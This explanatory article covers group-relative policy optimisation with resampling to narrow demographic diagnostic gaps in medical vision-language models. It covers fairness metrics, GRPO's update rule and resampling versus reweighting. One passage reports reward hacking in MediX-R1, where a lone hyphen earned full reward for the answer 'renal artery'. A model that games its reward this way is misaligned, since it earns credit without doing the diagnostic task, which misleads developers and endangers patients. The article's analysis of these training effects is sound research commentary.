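# Group-relative policy optimisation with resampling for reducing demographic disparities in medical vision-language models

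## What are demographic gaps in medical vision-language models, and how are they measured?

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) with resampling is a method for training medical AI models to diagnose one group of patients about as well as another. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model produces several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Resampling means drawing training cases from small patient groups more often than they occur in the data. *EQPO* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports the main test of the combination, on seven public collections of medical images.

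The vision-language models discussed here take images and text as input and answer in text. A user might supply a chest X-ray and ask whether it shows pneumonia, and the model writes a diagnosis, usually with some reasoning before it. Developers usually start from a model already trained on a very large set of images and text, then fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller set of medical cases with known diagnoses. GRPO is one way of fine-tuning. The review *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* also counts a simpler design as a vision-language model. Models of this kind turn an image and a sentence into two lists of numbers and measure how closely the lists match, without writing any text. Much of the evidence on unequal diagnosis comes from these matching models.

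A patient group is a set of patients who share an attribute such as sex, race or age bracket. A demographic gap is a difference in how well one model diagnoses different patient groups. The size of the gap depends on how performance is measured, and the same predictions can show a gap of 2 points on one measure and 20 on another.

### Gaps in recent tests

In the broadest recent measurement, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero, a matching model that learned from chest X-rays and their radiology reports without a list of correct diagnoses. To look for pneumonia, CheXzero compares the image with a sentence saying that the patient has pneumonia and another saying that the patient does not. The team ran it on five public collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam and measured underdiagnosis,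 which is how often the model clears a patient who is ill. On 666 X-rays from CheXpert, Stanford's collection, CheXzero detected three findings about as well as board-certified radiologists or better, but its underdiagnosis varied more by sex, age and race than theirs did.

The study covered 48 findings in PadChest, the Spanish collection, each with more than 100 cases. The share of missed cases differed by more than 5 percentage points between women and men for 31 findings, and by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and patients over 80 for 45 findings. I would trust this overall pattern more than the largest gaps for individual findings.

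The widest sex gap, 24.1 points for multiple nodules, was measured on 102 cases. The paper reports an interval of 22.5 to 26.0, but with so few cases split between two sexes, ordinary sampling error would be more than ten points in either direction.

Yang and colleagues examined CheXzero's errors on MIMIC, a collection of X-rays from a Boston hospital. Among patients whose X-rays showed an abnormality, the model called the X-ray clear about 20 percentage points more often for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. Groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms, so part of the gap may come from the cut-off. If a model generally gives young patients lower disease scores, a single cut-off will miss more of their disease, even if the model ranks young patients correctly relative to each other.

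For models that answer in text, the evidence is thinner and the gaps look smaller. Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,500 X-rays for each of three findings. Each set held 375 women with the finding, 375 women without it, and the same numbers of men. The prompts did not mention sex. The models detected disease about equally often in women and men. The clearest differences were among patients without the finding. Gemini correctly ruled out an enlarged heart in 40.5% of women and 49.3% of men, and Claude correctly ruled out fluid in the lungs in 42.4% of women and 49.9% of men. Most of the other intervals for the difference between women and men included zero. Three models, three findings and three measures gave 27 comparisons, and chance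 alone would make one or two of them look significant.

Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, tested a narrower effect by changing only the patient's stated race and sex in 286 published teaching cases and keeping the images the same. Across 123,552 responses from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, they found ten significant differences by race and concluded that the models are biased. However, they made 216 comparisons by race without correcting for how many they made, and at the 5% level about eleven would be significant even if the models ignored race. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of bias from demographic labels in the patient's history, and it does not test for gaps that come from the images.

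Some of the worst scores are in dermatology. On ten common skin diseases, *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports scores of 28.10% for MedGemma 1.5 and 9.80% for LLaVA-Med, both medical models, on patients with the darkest skin type, their worst group. The paper promotes a competing model. Worst-group scores also measure how badly a model serves one group rather than the gap between groups.

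### Why a model does worse for some patients

Resampling changes how often a model trains on each group's cases. Whether that can close a gap depends on what caused it.

Resampling most directly addresses gaps caused by a shortage of training cases, but the evidence for this cause is mixed. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, found weaker performance for minority age and sex groups. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis*, reviewed 63 studies, some of which deliberately varied the make-up of the training data. Performance differed significantly between women and men in a chest X-ray study, but was not significantly worse for the under-represented group in a study of brain scans.

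Disease prevalence also differs between groups, as Yang and colleagues confirmed for MIMIC. A model can learn that a disease is rare among young people and become less likely to diagnose it in them. To remove the effect of prevalence from the comparison, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, resampled their test set so that groups had equal weight while disease prevalence stayed the same. They kept a pre-trained chest X-ray model fixed and trained three classifiers on top of it. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a random diseased patient above a random healthy one, and still found gaps between groups. The most complex classifier had the best AUC for all eight findings but narrowed some gaps and widened others, so a model that performs better overall is not necessarily fairer.

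Groups may also differ in which diseases they come to the clinic with. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the effect of disease from that of skin colour. A skin-cancer model's balanced accuracy (the share of cases it gets right for each diagnosis, averaged across diagnoses) was 0.62 on familiar diseases and 0.21 on a dataset with many unfamiliar ones, such as eczema. With disease held broadly fixed, the gap between skin tones was 0.10 to 0.18 across four models, and one model did worst on the lightest group while another did worst on the darkest. The drop on unfamiliar diseases and the gap between skin tones come from different tasks, and the skin-tone test had only 55 to 77 images per group, so the ratio between them means little. Still, adding more dark-skinned patients to the training set will not teach a model to recognise eczema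 if none of them have it.

The labels themselves can also be wrong. In most large X-ray collections, software extracts the diagnoses from radiologists' reports. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a report that found no sign of pneumonia but that the software labelled as pneumonia. If such errors are more common in one group, part of the measured gap comes from wrong labels, and resampling that group would make the model train on those labels more often.

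Images also vary for reasons other than disease, such as the scanner, the processing, and the presence of tubes or drains. A model can learn to use a chest drain as a sign of the condition the drain treats. It can also infer demographics from the image. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a simple classifier trained on CheXzero's internal features identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while radiologists did little better than chance. This ability may not explain the gaps, however, because Gupta and colleagues found the largest gaps when they used the layers of their model that encoded race most weakly.

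### The measures, with a worked example

Suppose a model screens two patient groups for one disease. In Group A, 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. The model finds 80 of these 100 and raises 90 false alarms. In Group B, 10 of 100 patients have the disease. The model finds 6 of these 10 and raises 9 false alarms.

| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct answers ÷ all patients | 89.0% | 87.0% | 2.0 points |
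| Sensitivity (true positive rate) | diseased patients found ÷ all diseased patients | 80.0% | 60.0% | 20.0 points |
| False positive rate | false alarms ÷ all healthy patients | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 |
| False discovery rate | false alarms ÷ all positive predictions | 52.9% | 60.0% | 7.1 points |
| F1 | 2 × found ÷ (2 × found + false alarms + missed) | 0.593 | 0.480 | 0.113 |

F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, and is low whenever either is low. The gap in true positive rate is called the equal opportunity difference, and the gap in false discovery rate is called the predictive parity gap. With more than two groups, each gap is the highest group value minus the lowest.

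The accuracy gap is small because nine patients in ten are healthy, and the model handles healthy patients equally well in both groups. Its 20-point shortfall in sensitivity affects only the diseased tenth, and a tenth of 20 is 2. Pooling all 1,100 patients hides the problem further: overall sensitivity is 78.2%, close to the figure for the large group. (Group B's figure is itself fragile, since with ten diseased patients one more detection moves it by 10 points.)

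*Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025) favours the accuracy gap because doctors and patients readily understand it and because it translates into numbers of misdiagnoses. Those are real advantages, but the accuracy gap counts a missed disease and a false alarm as the same error. It can also differ widely from the gap in equalised odds, a criterion that requires equal true and false positive rates across groups. In *DUCX*, Xu, Jin and Li (2026) audited chest X-ray systems in which a language model calls on specialised imaging tools. With one language model, the accuracy gap between patients under 60 and older patients was 2.10 points, while the equalised odds gap was 20.79 points (interval 8.91 to 33.72). The questions were multiple choice, so the true and false positive rates describe answer options rather than diseases.

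Measures of demographic gaps can conflict, so no single one is enough. Suppose a third group of 1,000 patients includes only 20 with the disease, and the model has the same sensitivity (80%) and false positive rate (10%) as in group A. It detects 16 of the diseased patients and raises 98 false alarms, so its false discovery rate is 86%, compared with 52.9% in group A. Diseased patients in both groups have the same chance of detection, and healthy patients the same chance of a false alarm, but the difference in prevalence alone creates a predictive parity gap of 33 points.

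Gaps should also be interpreted alongside overall performance, because a model that performs poorly for every group can have small gaps. In a test of written X-ray reports, *FairLLaVA* (2026) found that the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B had the smallest gaps by race and age, but its overall quality score was 16.10, compared with 34.32 for the paper's own model. In the study by Haupt and colleagues, GPT-5.4 found only 4.3% of cases of fluid in the lungs. With equal numbers of women and men, its sensitivity gap could not have exceeded 8.6 points, even if every case it found had been in the same sex.

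Equity-scaled scores put level and spread into one number:

equity-scaled score = mean across groups ÷ (1 + standard deviation across groups)

The formula uses the standard deviation as a fraction, so 4.76 points becomes 0.0476. Dai and colleagues report that deviation for a model with a mean accuracy of 76.62%, and 76.62 ÷ 1.0476 gives their equity-scaled accuracy of 73.15%, up to rounding. In the worked example, the mean accuracy is 88% and the deviation is 1 point, so the score is 87.1%. The penalty is mild enough that a model with accuracies of 92% and 88% scores higher, at 88.2%, despite having twice the gap. The score also reflects only disparities in the metric it scales, so the 20-point difference in sensitivity lowers equity-scaled accuracy by less than one point.

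### Averaging over diagnoses

The worked example has one disease, but the seven collections that Dai and colleagues used have up to fourteen labels each. The team needed a single figure for each sex and for each of four age brackets. They treated every diagnosis as a separate yes-or-no question, computed the rate for each, and took the plain average of those rates within each collection and then across collections. This method, called macro-averaging, keeps common diagnoses from outweighing rare ones and gives a collection with 96 test records the same weight as one with 6,625.

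The diagnoses include "No Finding", "Benign" and "No Hemorrhage". For these labels, a true positive is a healthy patient whom the model classifies as healthy. A macro-averaged true positive rate therefore combines how often the model detects disease with how often it correctly identifies healthy patients, so it is not necessarily a measure of sensitivity to disease.

In the worked example, the model recognises 90% of healthy patients in both groups. Averaging that with sensitivity gives a "true positive rate" of 85% for group A and 75% for group B, so the equal opportunity difference falls from 20 points to 10 even though the model misses the same patients. For the label "healthy", a false positive is a diseased patient whom the model clears, which happens to 20% of diseased patients in group A and 40% in group B. Averaging these rates with the 10% false alarm rate in both groups gives false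 positive rates of 15% and 25%, which creates a 10-point gap where there was none.

In one example from the paper's detailed tables, Qwen-2.5-VL after plain GRPO training had a true positive rate of 0.500 for both sexes and all four age brackets on ISIC-2020, a collection of skin images labelled malignant or benign. A model that called every lesion benign would get exactly the same scores, so they are not enough to show that the model has moderate sensitivity that is equal across groups.

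On VinDr-Mammo, a set of mammograms with five grades, the same model scored 0.200 in three age brackets and 0.333 among patients over 75. These scores equal one fifth and one third, probably because only three of the five grades occur among the oldest patients in the test set, so their average covers three grades instead of five. That difference is enough to produce the 13-point gap in favour of the oldest women in the table.

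## How does GRPO train a medical model, and why might it favour the majority?

Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a less compute-intensive way of training a language model to solve mathematics problems. The standard method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward for each answer. GRPO removes this second model and instead compares each answer's score with the average score of all the language model's answers to the same question.

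The "group" in the name is this set of answers, or response group, not a group of patients. GRPO's formulas have no term for a patient's sex, age or race, so any tendency to favour the majority has to come from the mix of cases and from how often the model gets them right.

### One round of training

Each round starts with a batch of cases, 512 in the tests by Dai and colleagues. For each case, the model writes several rollouts, ten in those tests and 64 in the original work on mathematics. The model picks its words partly at random, so the rollouts can reach different diagnoses.

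A program then gives each rollout a reward. In their main experiments Dai and colleagues used an accuracy reward, which is 1 if the final diagnosis matches the label and 0 if it does not. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) ÷ σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its response group. A tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every word in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a lucky guess also reinforces any faulty reasoning that came before it.

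The last step is the update. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Let ρ be a token's probability under the model as it now stands, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the rollout. Training adjusts the model to increase

J = average of [ min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD ]

where the average runs over the tokens of each rollout, then over rollouts and cases. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With the common setting of ε = 0.2, a token in a good rollout earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20%, and lowering a token in a bad rollout by more than 20% brings no further gain. This stops a single batch from changing the model too much.

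The term βD is an optional penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the model as it was before training. D estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If q is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its current probability, D = q − ln q − 1, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04. Dai and colleagues switched the penalty off, as many developers now do. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the penalty keeps a model near the kind of answers on which a learned reward model is reliable. This is unnecessary when a rule checks answers against a label, because the rule is reliable whatever kind of answer the model gives.

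### A worked example with ten rollouts

Suppose a right diagnosis earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of ten rollouts are right. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.2) ÷ 0.4 = +2 and each wrong one has (0 − 0.2) ÷ 0.4 = −0.5. If nine are right, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so each right answer gets +0.33 and the single wrong one gets −3. Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare right answer and strongly discourages a rare wrong one.

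If none of the ten answers is right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that patient.

| Correct rollouts | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Size of update | Size without dividing by σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | none right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 10 | +3.00 | −0.33 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 2 of 10 | +2.00 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 5 of 10 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
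| 9 of 10 | +0.33 | −3.00 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 10 of 10 | 0 | none wrong | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns follow from a result that Bay and Yearick (2026) proved for rewards of 0 or 1 in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Before any clipping, each case moves the model away from its wrong answers and towards its right ones with a strength of σ, or σ² without the division by σ. Either way, the model learns most from cases it answers correctly about half the time.

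### What GRPO has achieved in medical models

In *Med-R1*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on multiple-choice questions about eight kinds of medical image, from CT scans to microscope slides. They trained a separate copy on each kind and tested every copy on all eight. Average accuracy was 38.11% before any fine-tuning, 54.07% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the correct answers directly, and 69.91% after GRPO. A model 36 times as large scored 68.05% without fine-tuning. The 69.91% includes each copy's score on the kind of image it was trained on, which was always above 92%. Without those scores, the average works out at about 66%, slightly below the larger model. The overall average rose to about 72.5% when the team trained the model to answer without writing out any reasoning.

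Free-form answers are harder to mark than multiple-choice ones. *MediX-R1* (Mullappilly, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) combines a second language model's judgement of whether the answer is right, a measure of how close its meaning is to the correct answer, and small bonuses for using the right format and naming the type of image into one reward. Training used about 51,000 examples. With GRPO, one starting model's average score rose from 0.376 to 0.431 on tasks with images and from 0.675 to 0.687 on text-only tasks. The largest version of MediX-R1 averaged 73.6% over 17 benchmarks, compared with 69.8% for the model it started from.

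Mullappilly and colleagues also encountered reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task. When they based the reward on closeness of meaning, a single hyphen earned full marks where the correct answer was "renal artery". GRPO strengthens whatever the reward favours, and this applies to the accuracy reward too.

Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Effective Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for Medical VQA in Vision-Language Models*, compared training methods on 10,000 questions about medical images, again with a version of Qwen2-VL-2B. Accuracy on 7,000 test questions was 47.29% before fine-tuning, 52.00% after the best supervised method and 58.04% after GRPO. Adding a reward for medically sound reasoning raised it to 59.86%. Also rewarding longer reasoning cut accuracy to 50.17%, or to 54.68% when the length reward applied only to correct answers.

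Their best result, 61.09%, came from Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a variant by Liu and colleagues that does not divide by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO also stops averaging over the length of each answer, so its gain over plain GRPO could come from either change. The gain is larger than sampling error in the test questions would explain, but repeating the training could give a different margin.

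So GRPO can improve medical models on average. None of these three studies reports accuracy by patient group, and Mullappilly and colleagues leave fairness analyses to future work.

### Larger patient groups supply more updates

GRPO counts every case in a batch equally, so a patient group's influence depends on its share of the cases. A group that makes up 1% of the data supplies about five cases in a batch of 512. In the training data of Dai and colleagues, chest X-rays from CheXpert make up about 80% of the records and lung ultrasound about 0.1%, so the largest patient groups in CheXpert strongly influence the whole run. Resampling addresses this part of the problem by changing how often each group's cases appear.

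The arithmetic is certain, but it does not show that the smaller group ends up with worse diagnoses. Dai and colleagues' proof that plain GRPO widens accuracy gaps between groups assumes that the groups start out equally accurate and that each improves in proportion to the updates from its own cases. In practice, a model can also learn about one group from another group's cases. If pneumonia looks the same in women and men, a model can learn to recognise it in women from X-rays of men. A group's size should matter most where a disease looks different in the smaller group, or where an update that helps one group harms another. This may be why the review by Xu, Li and colleagues found that under-representation hurt accuracy in some studies but not in others.

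### Cases that teach nothing

A case has no effect on training if all ten of its rewards are identical. Yu, Zhang and colleagues examined this problem in *DAPO* (2025), a modified version of GRPO for mathematics. As training progressed, the model got more questions right on every attempt, so fewer questions in each batch had any effect. Their solution, dynamic sampling, discards questions whose answers are all right or all wrong and draws new ones until the batch is full. Adding it to their other changes raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50.

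If the model is right with probability p on each attempt, the chance that a case is wasted because all n rollouts are right or all are wrong is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. When the model is right one time in twenty, ten rollouts are all wrong 60% of the time. With four rollouts, the number Lai and colleagues used, this rises to 81%.

Dai and colleagues argue that this stops the model from learning from "precisely the hard minority cases" that it always fails. That would follow if the model failed every attempt more often for minority patients than for others, but they support the argument by citing *DAPO*, which did not study patients and was mainly concerned with questions the model always got right. Bay and Yearick also found that a model was more likely to succeed on every attempt than to fail on every attempt. In a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, each attempted 64 times by one model, the model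 always solved 7.2% and never solved 4.0%.

Cases that the model always gets right can shift training the other way, towards the group it handles badly. If the model is right 95% of the time on every majority case and 60% of the time on every minority case, then with ten rollouts about 60% of the majority cases have no effect, compared with fewer than 1% of the minority cases. The minority then has more influence per patient. But if the model reaches 60% by always being right on some minority patients and always wrong on the rest, none of those patients contributes. Which patients drop out therefore depends on whether the model's mistakes are consistent, as well as on its average accuracy. Counting the cases in each patient group that the model fails on every rollout would show this directly.

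### Dividing by the standard deviation

Liu and colleagues pointed out that dividing by σ gives extra weight to questions with little variation in reward, and called this a difficulty bias. Dai and colleagues cite this bias as a reason to expect unfairness because, they write, the low-variation cases in clinical data tend to be easy ones from the majority.

The cited paper supports only half of this claim. Liu and colleagues describe extra weight for questions that are too hard as well as those that are too easy. As the table above shows, a case with one correct rollout out of ten has the same standard deviation as a case with nine, so dividing by it raises the weight of both from 0.09 to 0.30, or from 36% to 60% of the weight of an evenly split case. Whether this favours the majority depends on which patients' cases are easy and which are hard. If minority cases are harder, as Dai and colleagues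 suppose, the division gives them more weight too.

Bay and Yearick tested the effect of dividing by σ in a simulation of 6,000 questions with realistic starting difficulties and eight rollouts each. On the hardest quarter of questions, the success rate reached 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. This counts against the idea that the division simply favours easy cases. It is weak evidence about patients, though, because each simulated question had its own parameter, so learning one could not affect another. Part of the benefit may also just be faster learning, since σ never exceeds 0.5 and dividing by it makes every update at least twice as large.

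A better argument that GRPO neglects hard cases does not depend on the division. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, looked only at response groups with at least one right and one wrong answer, the only ones that affect the model. If the model is right 5% of the time on a case, any such group of ten responses has at least one right answer, so its mean is at least 0.1, twice the true rate. A right answer's advantage is therefore at most +3, when the true success rate would give it about +4.4. On easy cases the same effect makes the penalty for a wrong answer too small.

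The paper proves that this bias exists and reports that correcting for it improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. The bias would disadvantage a patient group whose cases are mostly hard for the model, whether or not that group is a minority.

### Rewarding the common diagnosis

The accuracy reward may be a larger problem than the normalisation. It penalises a missed disease and a false alarm equally, so the model maximises its expected reward by diagnosing a disease only when it is more likely present than absent. An uncommon disease with ambiguous signs almost never meets that threshold.

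In the previous section's screening example, where nine in ten patients were healthy, the model's accuracy was 89% in one group and 87% in the other. A model that labelled every patient healthy would be 90% accurate in both groups, so it would earn a higher accuracy reward.

GRPO's normalisation does not remove this incentive. If a model cannot tell apart 100 images, 90 from healthy patients and 10 from diseased ones, it gives the same mix of answers to all of them, so σ is on average the same for both kinds of patient. Each healthy case then pushes the model towards "healthy" as strongly as each diseased case pushes it towards "diseased", and the 90 healthy cases outweigh the 10 diseased ones whatever the current mix of answers. Once the model always answers "healthy", all the rollouts for each patient give the same answer, every advantage is zero, and the reward can no longer move the model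 back. A drift penalty could do so if the starting model gave more varied answers, but Dai and colleagues had switched theirs off.

The same incentive can widen gaps that come from differences in prevalence, because a model gets more reward if it requires stronger evidence of a disease in patients who rarely have it. Training rewards the model case by case, whereas the evaluation by Dai and colleagues averages over diagnoses. The evaluation therefore gives common diagnoses less weight than training does, and does not create the same incentive.

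The incentive follows from the definition of the reward, but it is less clear how often this incentive leads to constant predictions in real training. Qwen-2.5-VL's scores of exactly 0.500 on ISIC-2020 after plain GRPO are consistent with constant predictions, but the model could already have favoured one answer before training.

### Less varied answers and the training curves

GRPO can also make a model's answers less varied, a problem called entropy collapse. Yu and colleagues saw this in their early runs, where the rollouts for some questions became nearly identical, and they traced part of it to clipping. With ε = 0.2, clipping lets a token with a probability of 1% rise to only about 1.2% in one round, but it doesn't effectively limit a token at 90%. A rare diagnosis that starts at 1% would need about 22 rounds of the maximum increase to reach 50%. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 1.28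 so that unlikely answers can gain probability faster. Dai and colleagues argue that entropy collapse makes a medical model keep favouring whichever patients dominate each batch, but the evidence they cite for the collapse comes from language models trained on reasoning tasks, not from patients.

The most direct evidence on medical data comes from the training curves of Dai and colleagues, who tracked the difference in F1 between the best-served and worst-served patient groups under plain GRPO and under EQPO, their reweighting variant. The difference was smaller under EQPO, and the two methods moved further apart as training went on. Dai and colleagues read this as a sign that plain GRPO increasingly favours majority groups. However, the methods could also move apart because the difference shrinks under EQPO and stays the same under GRPO, and the size of the difference doesn't show whether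 the majority group is ahead. The curves also don't show which of the possible causes is responsible, because EQPO changes the weight of whole patient groups and leaves the accuracy reward, the clipping and the division by σ in place.

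## What does resampling change in GRPO training?

Resampling changes only which cases enter a batch. The rollouts, rewards and advantages work as before.

### The sampling probabilities

Suppose a training set has N cases, of which n belong to a particular patient group, so the group's share is f = n ÷ N. In ordinary training, each case has a probability of 1 ÷ N of filling any given place in a batch. With resampling, the developer chooses a target share a for the group, and each of its cases gets the probability

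p = a ÷ n

With K groups and equal targets, a is 1 ÷ K. The sampler can reach the targets by repeating cases from small groups (oversampling) or leaving out cases from large ones (undersampling).

Reweighting keeps the ordinary draw and multiplies each case's contribution to the update by a ÷ f. On average, both methods produce the same update. If G is the average update from one of the group's cases, resampling contributes a × G and reweighting contributes f × (a ÷ f) × G = a × G. With equal targets, the weight is proportional to 1 ÷ f, which is why this is called inverse-frequency reweighting.

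The table compares the methods for 10,000 majority patients, 100 minority patients and a batch of 512. A pass is 10,100 draws, equal to the total number of patients.

| | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority cases per batch, on average | 5 | 5 | 256 |
| Typical variation in that number | ±44% | ±44% | ±4% |
| Weight of each minority case | 1 | 50.5 | 1 |
| Weight of each majority case | 1 | 0.505 | 1 |
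| Draws per minority patient in one pass | 1 | 1 | 50.5 |
| Draws per majority patient in one pass | 1 | 1 | 0.505 |

Reweighting makes the update depend heavily on the few minority patients in each batch. Each has a weight of 50.5, and about 12% of batches contain two or fewer, while about 14% contain eight or more. The problem is worse if training splits the batch. Dai and colleagues divided their batches of 512 into mini-batches of 128, and at a ratio of 100 to 1, about 28% of such mini-batches would contain no minority patients.

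An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, worked out the size of this effect. For two groups whose cases produce updates G₁ and G₂, the average squared update from a single draw is

resampling: a₁G₁² + a₂G₂²

reweighting: (a₁² ÷ f₁)G₁² + (a₂² ÷ f₂)G₂²

In the example above, reweighting gives a value 25.5 times as high if G₁ and G₂ are equally large. The average update is the same, so the whole difference is extra variance.

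They then showed how this variance can harm training, using a model with one parameter and two possible solutions. The better solution suited a group that should have counted for 60% but made up only 10% of the data. Under their stability conditions, training stays near this solution at learning rates (step sizes) up to 2 with resampling, but only up to one third with reweighting. In a simulation at a learning rate of 0.5, training moved to the worse solution with reweighting but stayed near the better one with resampling.

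The simulation used one case per update. A large batch averages away much of the noise, and a lower learning rate also helps. But the problem also occurs outside toy models, since Dai and colleagues report numerical instability when they tried full inverse-frequency weights in their own method.

Resampling lowers variance but adds no information about the minority, because the 256 minority cases in each batch still come from the same 100 patients.

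### Repeated images, fresh answers

In supervised fine-tuning, a repeated case usually gives the model the same image and target text. Under GRPO, the model generates ten new answers each time the case is drawn. These answers may reach different diagnoses or follow different reasoning, and they reflect what the model has learned since the last draw, so the resulting update is not identical to the earlier one.

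GRPO also limits the effect of repetition, because patients whom the model always gets right stop contributing to the update. A demographic group that makes up half the batch may therefore contribute less than half of the update. Suppose a batch has 256 cases from each group, and the model gets all ten answers right on 80% of minority cases and 20% of majority cases, with mixed answers on the rest. About 51 minority and 205 majority cases then affect the model, so the minority supplies only a fifth of them.

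That could be harmless if the model has learned to diagnose the minority patients, but it may have memorised them instead. The image and its label stay the same at every draw, and on a yes-or-no question the reward fully reveals the label. A model that sees the same scan 50 times in a pass can learn to connect the diagnosis with a scratch or a text marker. It would then earn full reward on that patient without getting better at diagnosing other patients.

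Random changes to the image, such as flips or colour shifts, make this harder, but some could remove medically relevant information. The clearest check is the model's accuracy on patients from the same group who were not in the training data.

### What extra draws cannot supply

Extra draws help with patients whom the model occasionally diagnoses correctly. If it is right in one rollout out of a thousand, a draw of ten rollouts has about a 1% chance of containing a right answer. In the example, each minority patient is drawn 757 times over 15 passes, which would produce seven or eight useful response groups, whereas 15 ordinary draws would probably produce none. If the model is never right about a patient, the extra draws don't help, but a hint, a better starting model or a reward for partly correct answers might.

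Resampling also repeats any errors in the labels. If 5% of the minority's labels are wrong, these cases make up 0.05% of an ordinary batch and 2.5% of a balanced one. GRPO can increase the effect of these errors as training progresses, because correctly labelled patients stop affecting the model once it always gets them right, while a mislabelled patient continues to affect it as long as its answers vary. When nine answers are medically correct and one matches the wrong label, GRPO gives the mistaken answer an advantage of +3.

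Some images do not show what the label records, perhaps because the scan is blurred or the disease is not visible from that angle. Drawing these images more often gives the model no better evidence, so it can only memorise the label or guess the diagnosis most common among similar-looking patients.

### Balancing patients can change how common a disease is

The prevalence of a disease in a balanced batch is the average of its prevalence in each group, weighted by the target shares. If the groups differ in prevalence, balancing them changes how often the model trains on cases of the disease.

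On the skin images of ISIC-2020, balancing the age brackets could nearly double the share of malignant lesions in training. Qwen-2.5-VL's scores suggest that it called every lesion benign after plain GRPO. If so, its accuracy in each bracket equals the share of benign lesions, and the malignant share is about 1.3% at ages 18 to 25, 0.9% at 26 to 50, 2.5% at 51 to 75 and 11% above 75. Giving the four brackets equal shares would raise the overall malignant share from roughly 2% to 3.9%, and about 70% of the malignant lesions in a batch would come from patients over 75. Balancing women and men would hardly change the overall share, because their rates are similar.

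The shift could lead the model to diagnose cancer more often, which could help or harm patients. In the resampled data, lesions in older patients would still be far more likely to be malignant than those in younger patients. To remove this link between age and cancer, the sampler would also have to balance the diagnoses within each age bracket. But the link is partly real, and a model trained without it may raise too many false alarms in young patients.

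Balancing every attribute at once also leaves too few patients in each group. The seven collections have 35 diagnosis labels in total. Five collections record both age and sex and two record only age, which gives 252 combinations of collection, diagnosis, age bracket and sex. A batch of 512 divided equally among these combinations would contain about two cases of each.

The 266 training recordings in COVID-BLUES, the lung ultrasound collection, would be split across eight of these cells. The whole collection covers 63 patients, so cells would average fewer than eight people each, and the sampler would draw each recording about 32 times per pass. Other cells may be empty. The brain haemorrhage results, for example, include nobody over 75. Chest X-rays are also a problem because one image can show several findings and so belong to several cells.

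### Where the method came from

Dai and colleagues trace their resampling to *Fairness in Cardiac MR Image Analysis* (Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues, 2021), a study of models that outline the heart's chambers and muscle on MRI scans. The study used data from 5,903 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and about 80% of them were White. The team measured the quality of the outlines with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and an expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas.

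With ordinary training, the average score was 93.5% for White participants, 85.9% for Black participants and 84.5% for mixed-race participants. When the team filled every batch with equal numbers from six racial groups, the scores for Black and mixed-race participants rose to 93.1% and 93.8%, and the standard deviation across the six groups fell from 3.25 to 1.22 points. The average across groups implies that the score for White participants fell to about 90.9%, which would move them from the highest-scoring group to the lowest.

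Puyol-Antón and colleagues also tried balancing the data by discarding participants until each group had 87. This reduced the standard deviation between groups to 0.65 points, but every group did worse, and the average score fell from 87.7% to 80.3%.

The gains from balanced batches are large, but the smallest group had only about ten people in the test set. The paper also gives two baseline scores for Chinese participants, 83.8% and 87.6%, so the exact reduction in the gap is uncertain.

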